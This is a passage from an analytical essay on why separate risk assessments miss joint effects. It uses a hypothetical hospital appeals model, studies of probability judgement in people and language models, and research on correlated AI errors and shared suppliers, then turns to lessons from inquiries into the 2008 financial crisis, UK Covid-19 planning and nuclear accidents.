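Suppose the hospitals ask an assessor where the appeals model's first serious incident will occur. The form has four lines for places inside healthcare and one for everywhere else. The assessor believes the chance of "everywhere else" is 5%, but gives that belief only three quarters of the weight and gives the rest to an equal split across the lines. An equal split gives each of the five lines 20%, so the assessor's answer for "everywhere else" is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 9%. If the form divides "everywhere else" into four lines, those lines make up half of the eight on the form. The assessor's answers for them then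 add up to 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 16%, which is nearly double the earlier figure even though the assessor has no new evidence.

This pull could also explain why separate judgements add up to more than 100%. A yes-or-no question has two possible answers, so a pull towards equal shares would move every answer towards 50%. Four equally likely places would each get about 31% instead of 25%, for a total of 125%. With only two places, the total would stay at 100%, as support theory also predicts.

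The murder story helps to separate the two explanations. People who know more should rely less on equal shares. But when Koehler and colleagues gave people more information about the suspects, the total rose, which support theory predicts and the pull towards equal shares does not.

### Judging 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest recent list of AI harms with probabilities attached. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds, and could read each other's reasons and revise their answers between rounds. They divided their probabilities among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks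 at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

Several of the risks could come true together, so these answers are not inconsistent in the way the doctors' were. The categories also overlap. As Saeri and colleagues say, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". This makes inflated probabilities harder to detect, because no total for overlapping harms is obviously too high, whereas a doctor whose probabilities add up to 164% has clearly made a mistake.

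The chance of at least one catastrophe in five years depends heavily on how much the 24 risks overlap. If they were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, it would be about 89%. If they were all routes to the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%. Researchers could test for subadditivity by asking the same experts for the chance of any AI catastrophe at all. An answer well below what their separate ratings imply, after allowing for overlap, would be a sign of it.

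The five-level scale might also have affected the answers. An equal split across five levels puts 20% on each, so an expert who thought a catastrophe impossible but moved a quarter of the way toward an equal split would still answer 5%. All 24 risks were rated above 5%, even in a scenario with practical safety measures. This does not show that the estimates are too high, since many of the experts may have good reasons for them. The study did not vary the list or the scale, so it does not show how much either affected the answers.

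A narrow scope probably makes the two errors reinforce each other. Assessors know the harms inside their scope well and tend to divide them finely, and they put the rest in one line or leave them out. The hospitals' form might have twelve rated lines for errors in letters and a single line for "other effects". Rating the letter errors separately would push their combined figure up, while the single line would keep the figure for everything else down. Adding ten more lines about letters would make the comparison worse. A longer list is more accurate only if the new lines correct an imbalance, and assessors need evidence from outside the list to find that imbalance.

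### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Assessors can now ask a language model for probabilities, so it matters whether models react to wording as people do. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that earlier models often broke the rules of probability. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found that GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up almost exactly to 100%. People were less consistent on the same questions, which were about the 2020 US election. However, this comparison did not test unpacking, which concerns events with several parts.

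The most direct test is in *Beyond Calibration* (2026), where Li, He and Li gave two models 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. When asked about each label separately, Jev, a commercial model built to answer questions with probabilities, showed the human pattern, giving three probabilities that added up to 114% on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, they added up to only 71% when the researchers took them from the probabilities it assigned to possible first words of its answer.

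Neither model showed the unpacking effect. Li and colleagues compared "the label is not X" with "the label is either Y or Z", which means the same thing here. Support theory predicts a higher probability for the version that lists the parts, but Jev gave it a probability 5 points lower and Qwen 6 points lower. This was a hard test for the theory, though, because every question repeated the definitions of all three labels, so the longer wording could not bring up a forgotten possibility the way a list of AI harms can.

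Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models to forecast stock returns, with each question in a separate session. They measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. In one especially inconsistent set of answers, a model gave 40% to one range of returns, 38% to the next range and 82% to the two combined. It gave the whole a higher probability than the sum of its parts, which is the reverse of subadditivity. The most inconsistent model allowed about 100 times as much profit as the most consistent one. Forecasts were also less consistent when questions linked two stocks, which suggests that models may judge joint effects poorly.

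Andrews and Sarkar removed nearly all the inconsistency by asking about all 14 events in a single question, though they tried this on only one model, GPT-OSS-120B. Newer models may be more consistent without this change. In *Latent Coherence* (2026), two of seven frontier models were within about 2 percentage points of consistency on average, though three others were persistently inconsistent.

None of these experiments asked a model about AI harms, and consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and whose probabilities are perfectly consistent. Similarly, a model could give the hospitals consistent probabilities for every harm on their list without anyone noticing that the list leaves out the courts.

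## How can sound separate assessments miss a joint effect?

Better judgement would prevent only some of the omissions described so far. Suppose every hospital that adopts the appeals model lists every harm from its own deployment and estimates each one's probability correctly. The hospitals can still miss a joint effect, because it may depend on whether they share a supplier, how many appeals they send in total, or how insurers respond. No hospital can learn these things by studying its own deployment more carefully.

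### One supplier for ten organisations

Suppose ten organisations each rely on an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing in any given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. If all ten systems run on one supplier's model and fail only when that model fails, the chance is 1%.

| | Ten independent systems | Ten systems, one supplier |
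|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of failure in each separate assessment | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one system fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that at least two fail | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

The two cases have identical separate assessments and the same average number of failures. A regulator who added up all ten assessments couldn't tell which case applied without knowing who the suppliers were.

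Sharing a supplier is worse than using separate ones when the organisations are each other's backup. A hospital whose system is down can borrow staff from its neighbour, unless the neighbour's system is down too. But if each failure simply costs the affected organisation $1 million, the average yearly loss is $100,000 whether or not they share a supplier, and sharing makes years with any failure much rarer.

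The supplier can create a joint risk even if it causes only a minority of the failures. Suppose each of the ten organisations has a 0.9% chance of a failure of its own and a 0.1% chance of one that starts with the supplier and affects all ten. Each assessment still gives a risk of about 1%, and each organisation can reasonably treat the supplier as a minor risk, since nine tenths of its expected failures have other causes. But the chance that all ten fail together is about 0.1%, almost all of it due to the supplier.

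Hacker and colleagues distinguish the risk from one widely adopted model from the risk that different models fail together. Buying from several suppliers reduces dependence on any one model, but it may do little to prevent models from failing together if they were trained on similar data and make the same mistakes.

### A limit that no hospital reaches alone

Suppose the reviewers for a region's insurers can handle 10,000 appeals a month and currently receive 7,000. Ten hospitals adopt the appeals model, and each sends 500 more appeals a month than before. Each hospital's assessor adds 500 to 7,000, gets 7,500 and correctly concludes that the reviewers can cope. But together the ten hospitals add 5,000, so the reviewers receive 12,000 a month. The backlog grows by 2,000 a month and reaches 24,000 after a year, which is 2.4 months of work.

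The monthly growth of the backlog is

max(0, appeals received − 10,000)

Each of the ten hospitals, considered alone, would cause no delay, so their estimates of harm add up to zero even if their combined appeals cause one. Adding up the extra appeals each hospital expects to send would reveal the problem. A hospital that expects to cause no delay should therefore still state how many appeals it will send, so that someone else can calculate the total.

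It is also hard to say which hospital caused the backlog. If one of the ten withdrew, the reviewers would still receive 11,500 appeals, so each hospital can truthfully say that the backlog would exist without it. Four would have to withdraw before the backlog stopped growing.

The hospitals miss the overload only because they all start from the same figure of 7,000. If they launched one at a time and each used the latest count, the first six would bring the total to exactly 10,000 and the seventh would foresee the overload. They are more likely to miss it if they all plan in the same few months, or if the only published total is a year old. The reviewers themselves will probably notice the overload soon after the launches, so this kind of effect may become obvious only after deployment.

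Rules on reporting incidents may not help much in the meantime. Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report near misses and no mechanism for adding up small related incidents. A hospital whose patients wait an extra week would probably have nothing to report under rules like these.

### Costs that move and come back

A deployment can also raise costs in another sector. Suppose each hospital used to write 100 appeals a month by hand, at $60 each. With the model it writes 600, at $10 each, so it still spends $6,000. If insurers spend $50 handling each appeal, their monthly cost per hospital rises from $5,000 to $30,000. The hospital's accounts correctly show no increase, because the extra $25,000 is in the insurers' accounts.

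The insurers are unlikely to leave things there. They may adopt a model of their own, and if it makes refusals cheaper to write and defend, they may refuse more claims. Suppose every 100 extra appeals lead to 50 extra refusals, and the hospitals appeal all of them. The original 5,000 extra appeals then lead to 2,500 more, those lead to 1,250 more, and so on. The total increase is

5,000 / (1 − 0.5) = 10,000

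The reviewers would receive 17,000 appeals a month rather than 12,000. But insurers might instead decide that weak refusals are no longer worth defending. If every 100 extra appeals lead to 50 fewer refusals, the increase would be 5,000 / (1 + 0.5), or about 3,300, and the reviewers would be only slightly over their limit.

The hospitals can't tell from their own records which of these will happen, and the insurers may not know until they have to decide. With a wider scope, the hospitals would ask how the insurers might react, but they still wouldn't have the answer. Their accuracy tests would also go out of date if the insurers started using a model, because results measured against insurers' staff would not show how often the letters succeed against the model.

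Environmental researchers study a similar reaction, the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper, so people use more of it. If an AI company halves the energy needed for each task and its customers then run three times as many tasks, an engineer who assesses a single task will correctly report a saving, but total energy use will rise by half.

In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an expert assessment with German government funding, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) count rebound effects among the ways AI could harm the environment indirectly. They define systemic environmental risks as harms that cross sectors and arise mainly from AI's integration into society and infrastructure rather than from its own use of electricity and water. By this definition, an assessor could measure a data centre's consumption perfectly without assessing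 the systemic risks.

Schön and colleagues say that estimates of these risks are uncertain. They present their case studies of farming, oil and gas, and waste management, each drawing on two interviews, as illustrations rather than evidence of how common the problems are. They also report that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite efficiency improvements and more purchases of renewable energy. The increase is consistent with a rebound but doesn't establish one, because demand for AI might have grown just as fast without the efficiency improvements.

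### Applicants whom every employer rejects

The evidence on AI is much stronger for shared dependence than for overloads or displaced costs. Researchers have measured shared dependence in systems that employers used, while the examples of overloaded reviewers and reacting insurers are models with invented numbers.

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where one pest can destroy the whole harvest if everyone plants the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts an early case from Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book. Kyle Behm applied for job after job, was turned down each time, and eventually learned that the firms all used the same hiring algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed monoculture formally in 2021, and a year later Bommasani and colleagues warned that it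 could shut the same people out everywhere.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested this with records from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% failed the screening for all four. If each position had independently screened out the average share of applicants, 41.8%, only about 3% would have failed all four. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed all ten, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation.

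These comparisons are only approximate, because positions differ in how many people they turn away. The researchers' own baseline allowed for those differences and assumed that rejections were independent. Total rejection was still more common than the baseline predicted, however many applications people submitted. The researchers then applied the baseline to an earlier experiment with 108 large US employers, which probably did not share a single vendor, and it accurately predicted the number of total rejections.

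An employer that examined only its own applicants could not have found this pattern. But the study does not show that the rejections were mistaken. Some people may have been poor candidates for every job they applied for, and pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone many times. When the researchers applied 495 of the company's models to 939 applicants, even the least successful applicant passed 52 of them. However, applicants would have needed about 25 applications, rather than 10, to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%.

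An assessor who looked at only one employer would have missed the repeated rejections, but the same records show that assessing all of the vendor's positions together can also hide harm. US regulators look for discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's. Across all positions, the models passed 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below the threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin.

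Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture does as much harm as its critics suppose, though Raghavan helped start this line of research. Their main argument is that the number of jobs is limited. If every firm ranks candidates the same way, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on until the jobs are filled. The same number of people end up without work as when every firm ranks candidates differently, although they may be different people.

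This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment. It is less relevant to the appeals model, because the total number of bad letters can vary. If all ten hospitals' models misread the same policy clause, bad letters for patients at one hospital do not mean fewer bad letters for patients at another.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Hospitals that buy from different companies may expect their models to make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this assumption on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate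 models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. All the firms were filling the same kind of job, so some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for it.

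More recent models also share a large part of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91–93% of the time on the main test. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions.

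That correlation makes one model a much weaker check on another. Two models that are each wrong on 8% of questions would both be wrong on 0.64% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.56, they are both wrong on about 4.8%. The second model therefore misses about 60% of the first model's mistakes, while an independent checker with the same accuracy would miss 8%.

For larger groups, Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

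n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their main group consisted of five older open-weight models, each used with two kinds of prompt, making ten judges. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Ten copies of one model are equivalent to even fewer. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model in a simulated market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the market was slightly less accurate than a single agent.

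Some pairs of models do fail separately. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviations of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. Hossain and colleagues likewise found a correlation of just 0.07 between frontier models and the weaker open-weight ones. A buyer who wants independent errors can perhaps get them, but has to test particular models together on the task in question, because choosing models from different companies is not enough.

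All these measurements depend on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that researchers have often expected too little. Two students can both fail the hardest exam questions without copying from each other. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent monoculture disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

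Hossain and colleagues' second experiment complicates this conclusion. Researchers usually infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, questions in it will look hard, and adjusting for difficulty will remove the correlation the researchers wanted to find. Hossain and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring difficulty with a separate group of weaker models. After this adjustment, the average correlation between frontier models hardly changed on the main test, going from 0.465 to 0.467. This suggests that frontier models share more than a tendency to fail on hard questions, although the questions that are hard for weak models may not be the same ones that are hard for strong models.

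Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten groups of tests. Even after allowing for some wrong answers being more tempting than others, they found that models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. This excess agreement was about half as large in the pairs with the most different writing patterns as in the most similar pairs, which suggests that real differences between models reduce shared failures.

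If ten models misread the same policy clause, the bad letters go out together, and the effect on patients is the same whether the models learned from the same data or the clause is just badly written. The remedy does depend on the cause. Switching suppliers might help if the mistake comes from one company's training, but if the clause is confusing, the hospitals would do better to ask the insurer to rewrite it.

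These studies measured errors on tests, in simulations and in repeated trials, not in hospitals or banks. They give reason to doubt that systems from ten suppliers would fail independently, but they don't show how often several organisations' systems will fail together in use.

### The suppliers that financial firms share

Since the 2008 crisis, financial regulators have watched for weaknesses that firms share, and they have begun to count shared AI suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that outside companies supplied a third of the AI uses that firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. The top three suppliers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers.

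The Bank has since repeated the survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that more than half of the firms' most important systems now use AI from outside companies. Comparing the two surveys' figures doesn't show how fast dependence is growing, because the earlier figure covered all uses of AI and the later one covered only the most important systems.

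The cloud figure is higher than the model figure, so two banks that choose different models may still run them on the same company's computers. Each bank could write a sound assessment of its own model without finding out what the other uses.

The surveys measure how many firms name the same suppliers, not how likely a supplier's failure is to stop them all. Some firms may have a replacement ready, and others may use the supplier only for minor tasks. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which advises the world's financial regulators, therefore examined how critical AI suppliers are and how easily firms could replace them, as well as market concentration. The Board considers dependence on outside suppliers one of the hardest AI risks to monitor, partly because it found that regulators have limited data and that AI supply is not transparent.

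## What have inquiries found after risks were missed?

After failing to prevent a crisis, financial regulators began looking for weaknesses that firms share. Investigators have since examined why risk assessors missed the danger, and others have done the same for Covid-19 and nuclear accidents. Unlike the laboratory experiments, their reports cover real assessments by experienced people. They also describe timely warnings that nobody acted on, a problem that a wider scope would not have fixed.

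### Finance

In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II asked economists in London why nobody had noticed that the credit crunch was coming. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held a forum on her question, and its two convenors wrote to her in July 2009. Besley and Hennessy (2009), in *The Global Financial Crisis*, wrote that one major bank was said to have had 4,000 risk managers. But most risk calculations covered "slices of financial activity", such as a single loan or product, and left out the risk to the financial system as a whole.

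According to the letter, everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly. "Individual risks may rightly have been viewed as small", but the combined risk was vast and no single authority had jurisdiction over it. The ten hospitals that each correctly expect to cause no backlog are in the same position. Besley and Hennessy suggested that the Treasury, the Bank of England and other public bodies develop a shared way to scan for future dangers.

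The letter summarises a forum discussion, and several participants held senior posts at the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator. It suited them to conclude that everyone had done their own job well and that the failure was collective. The letter may also understate the banks' responsibility. Many analysts partly blame the very high borrowing of individual institutions, which a bank's own risk managers could see without looking at other banks.

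The International Monetary Fund (IMF) should have been better placed to see the financial crisis coming, because its job includes monitoring the whole world economy. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Lamdany and Wagner, 2011) evaluated its work from 2004 to 2007 and found that it had given few clear warnings. After the Asian crisis of the 1990s, the IMF had started a regular "Vulnerability Exercise" to look for weak economies. Members of its own board had asked for advanced economies to be included, but the exercise left them out, and the next crisis began in one of them, the United States.

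Adding the United States to the IMF's Vulnerability Exercise might not have made much difference. The IMF also reviewed the American and British economies individually, and it largely endorsed both countries' policies and financial practices. The American review covered the country's banks and house prices, which the Vulnerability Exercise did not, but the IMF underestimated the danger in both.

Lamdany and Wagner put more weight on groupthink, internal divisions, and a belief that large advanced economies were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. The IMF's report on financial stability mentioned some of the risks in general terms, but its report on the world economy did not reflect them. According to a column on the economics website VoxEU, the IMF expected no wider financial or international effects even after American house prices had begun to fall. The IMF Independent Evaluation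 Office (2011) wrote that the IMF's review process did not "connect the dots".

The evaluators recommended that the IMF encourage dissent, integrate its work on economies with its work on financial firms, and overcome its "silo mentality". IMF staff responded that they had cited many of the weaknesses in Britain and America, but conceded that they had misjudged how much these mattered to the system (IMF, 2011). An organisation with a wide scope can evidently still miss a systemic effect if each of its teams has a narrow scope.

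### Public health

The UK government keeps a national assessment of the emergencies the country could face. Before 2020, officials grouped similar risks in this assessment and described each group through one "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible example. Infectious diseases had two of these scenarios. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, sets out what officials assumed about each in 2019.

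| | Influenza pandemic | Other emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Other casualties | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Countermeasures assumed | None | Basic contact tracing |

Covid-19 fitted neither column. It was not influenza, and by June 2023 the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving it.

The second column effectively covered every new disease except influenza. Officials based it on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, which killed 774 people worldwide. In 2013 their expert committee had called another outbreak of a new disease likely, but declined to say more about its likelihood or impact. The Department of Health still gave it a worst case of a few hundred deaths. Officials chose one mild example to represent the whole category, and the result was much the same as in the car experiment, where people forgot categories.

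Hallett found five major flaws in the UK's approach to assessing risk, the first of which was reliance on a single pandemic scenario. In 2014 and 2016, the assessment excluded any event with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. A coronavirus pandemic would almost certainly have met this threshold, because two dangerous new coronaviruses had appeared since 2002. It was missing because officials assumed that influenza could represent all pandemics.

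The second flaw was a lack of attention to prevention. Because the influenza scenario assumed no countermeasures, planners prepared to cope with mass illness rather than to stop it. The other scenario assumed contact tracing would work, but only for an outbreak of about 2,000 cases. Nobody planned for a nationwide outbreak that needed contact tracing, so the UK had no system for testing and tracing on that scale.

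Hallett's third criticism is the most relevant to systemic effects. The assessments mostly treated emergencies one at a time and did not properly consider how a pandemic, or the government's response to it, could set off further crises. For example, a lockdown protects health but damages the economy. The government then borrows to support people, and may later have less to spend on healthcare. The UK's economic output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. In April 2022, a government board noted that the assessments still included no full study of the risks of measures such as lockdowns.

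The fourth flaw concerned vulnerable people. Most plans that defined vulnerability did so by medical condition, and overlooked poverty and other social disadvantages that made people more likely to fall ill or to suffer from the restrictions. Finally, the assessment took too little account of what the country could do. Hallett argues that the ability to test and trace at scale would itself have reduced the risk, so officials could not judge the risk properly without considering whether the country had that ability.

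Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland could have caught some of these mistakes by making their own assessments. But the Scottish version largely just replaced the UK's population figures with Scotland's, Wales had no national risk register, and Northern Ireland did not update its assessment between 2013 and the pandemic. The four governments relied on essentially one assessment, so its flaws affected them all.

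Hallett also criticised the practice of giving each risk to a "lead department". The health department led on pandemics, but it could not order the Home Office to build health facilities at the border or make the Treasury pay for economic support. She recommended abolishing this model for emergencies that affect the whole of government. The Cabinet Office, which has the prime minister's authority behind it, would take charge of preparing for them instead. The government's 2022 review had found that departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility and the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up.

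Her other recommendations include:

- a wider range of scenarios, with an analysis of how different risks could combine
- separate attention to the circumstances of each of the four nations
- a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years
- outside "red teams" to challenge official advice
- an independent statutory body to advise on preparing for emergencies.

The UK government had made some changes before Hallett reported. Its 2022 assessment included more general pandemic scenarios and guidance on vulnerable groups, but she found no apparent reference in it to interconnected risks. She also found no evidence of progress on them in the government's December 2023 update. In autumn 2025, the UK held a national pandemic exercise, Pegasus.

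### Nuclear power

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the plan was to calculate the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures and combine them into one overall figure. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

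Rasmussen's team studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100. But one of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that made one route to a meltdown ten times less likely, and many other reactors did not have it. The team also concluded that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the overall risk.

After Congressman Morris Udall raised concerns about the study, in 1977 the new US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a group to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and human error mattered as little as the study claimed. They also thought the study dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once.

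But the reviewers could not tell whether the study's probability of a meltdown was too high or too low. Some omissions had made reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, the calculations did not account for operators' ability to improvise, which staff had shown during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. The reviewers were sure only that the study had understated its uncertainty, which it put at a factor of 5.

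Lewis and colleagues also accepted that no fault tree can include every possible accident. They argued that a study is complete enough if the analysts can show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the risk. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk, and nobody had demonstrated one that large in the three years since the study's publication. Some of the reviewers still had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was more confident. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, the study had understated the risk by a factor of less than 4, if at all, and had more likely overstated it.

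The reviewers recommended that the regulator use fault trees more widely, state the limits of its knowledge, and avoid treating the results as absolute probabilities where data were poor. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that peer review had been inadequate. A former senior official, quoted in a history from the commission, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff". Criticising an assessment's omissions can therefore backfire if people abandon the method instead of extending it.

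The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan showed how much it can matter when failures share a cause. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and within an hour the resulting tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. In its 2015 report on the accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency called for safety assessments to consider natural hazards that strike together or one after another, and their effects on several reactors at the same site. Most earlier assessments had looked at one reactor at a time.

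### Warnings that nobody acted on

In all three fields, there are cases where someone identified a danger beforehand and the people in charge did nothing. A narrow scope cannot fully explain these cases.

Besley and Hennessy told the Queen that many people had foreseen a financial crisis, though not its exact form or timing. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had repeatedly said that markets did not seem to reflect risks properly, and the Bank of England had issued many similar warnings. In 2011, the majority of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis had been avoidable and that financial leaders and public officials had ignored warnings. The Commission did not make policy recommendations because Congress had asked it to explain the crisis.

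In their letter, Besley and Hennessy mainly blame a failure of collective imagination, which a wider scope might have helped with. The Commission's majority put more blame on people who had the information and the power to act. Both can be partly right, because the risk managers inside banks and the officials who supervised those banks knew different things. The narrow scope probably explains more about the risk managers than about the officials, some of whom were looking at the whole system and were worried by it.

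Scope and inaction are harder to separate in the UK's pandemic planning. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that the national assessment did not do enough to encourage prevention, and raised the point with officials twice more in 2014. He told Hallett he had begun "to sound like a broken record". In July 2019 his successor, Patrick Vallance, warned that the assessment did not properly capture connections between risks. The official in charge agreed to explore this, but the pandemic began within months. Both men pointed out gaps in the assessment's scope, so the failure was partly that the government refused to widen it or was too slow to do so.

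Governments sometimes prepared poorly even for risks that their assessments covered. Influenza had been the highest-ranked emergency since 2005, yet the government did not update its 2011 influenza strategy before Covid-19 arrived. In Northern Ireland, the health department warned in its 2018–2019 risk register that poor planning might leave the health service unable to respond to an emergency, but the Inquiry heard that the department lacked the resources to do enough about it. A separate scenario for a coronavirus pandemic might have led to better plans for testing, but it might also have led to another strategy that the government did not update.

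The best example of a failure to act concerns the Reactor Safety Study, which found that human error and small leaks of cooling water contributed substantially to the risk. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the regulator's research nor its rules gave these findings enough priority. In March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania failed to close, and cooling water escaped. An indicator wrongly showed that the valve had closed, and the operators' reactions made the accident worse. Freudenburg (1991), in *Organizational Management of Long-Term Risks*, uses the accident to illustrate misplaced confidence that experts have foreseen every kind of failure. His point may hold for the exact sequence of events, but the study had already identified the general type of accident as important.

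The Fukushima disaster was also largely a failure to act. The Japanese parliament's investigators reported in 2012 that the plant's owner, TEPCO, and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. They called the disaster man-made. The wider assessments the International Atomic Energy Agency wanted would have described the danger better, but the people responsible already knew enough to start protecting the generators.

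### Selection and hindsight

Studying only disasters can make a harmless narrow scope look like a cause. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 assessments have a narrow scope and 100 have a wide one, and that a disaster follows 1% of each kind. Investigators will find that nine of the ten disasters followed a narrow assessment, although the scope made no difference. If a narrow scope instead tripled the chance of disaster, they would find that 27 of 28 disasters followed a narrow assessment. Someone who read only the inquiries would struggle to tell these two situations apart.

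Freudenburg, who was writing for the state of Nevada about plans to send nuclear waste there, accepted that even dramatic accidents cannot establish whether there is a general weakness in how experts assess risk. But he gave a reason to expect one. An analyst who examines a single shipment of waste may overlook a design error in the container, which would affect every shipment that uses the same design. This argument does not depend on counting disasters, but it does not show how common such errors are.

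Hindsight also makes omissions look more obvious than they were, and investigators cannot forget how events turned out. Fischhoff, who led the car experiment, tested the effect of hindsight in 1975 by giving people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who learned the outcome rated it as more likely than those who did not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

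Lamdany and Wagner tried to limit this problem by judging the IMF only on whether it had identified the growing weaknesses and warned its members about them, not on whether it had predicted the crisis, its timing or its size. This standard is fairer, but evaluators still have to decide which weaknesses were important when they already know which ones turned out to matter.

Several UK government bodies told the Covid-19 Inquiry that the pandemic had been a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have expected. Hallett rejected this, because SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had already shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible. Her case rests largely on documents from before 2020, so hindsight cannot explain all of it. Still, the government's focus on influenza was easier to defend at the time than it is now. Experts across the Western world considered influenza the greatest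 pandemic threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the national assessment from 2016 to 2020, said that her team did not have the capacity to develop many pandemic scenarios. Limited capacity is a reasonable argument against developing dozens of scenarios, but a much weaker one against adding a single scenario for a large pandemic of another disease.

Warnings also have a selection problem, because investigators look for the ones that came true. The Bank of England published its financial stability reports twice a year, and an official who acted on every concern in them would have intervened constantly. Before 2008, the IMF urgently warned that imbalances in trade and lending between countries could cause a sudden fall in the dollar and then a global recession. The recession came, but it did not start that way. To judge whether officials were wrong to ignore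 a warning, we would also need to know how many equally serious warnings did not come true.

### Comparisons with assessments that worked

A better test would compare failures with similar cases that turned out well. The three fields contain a few such comparisons, but none completely isolates the effect of scope.

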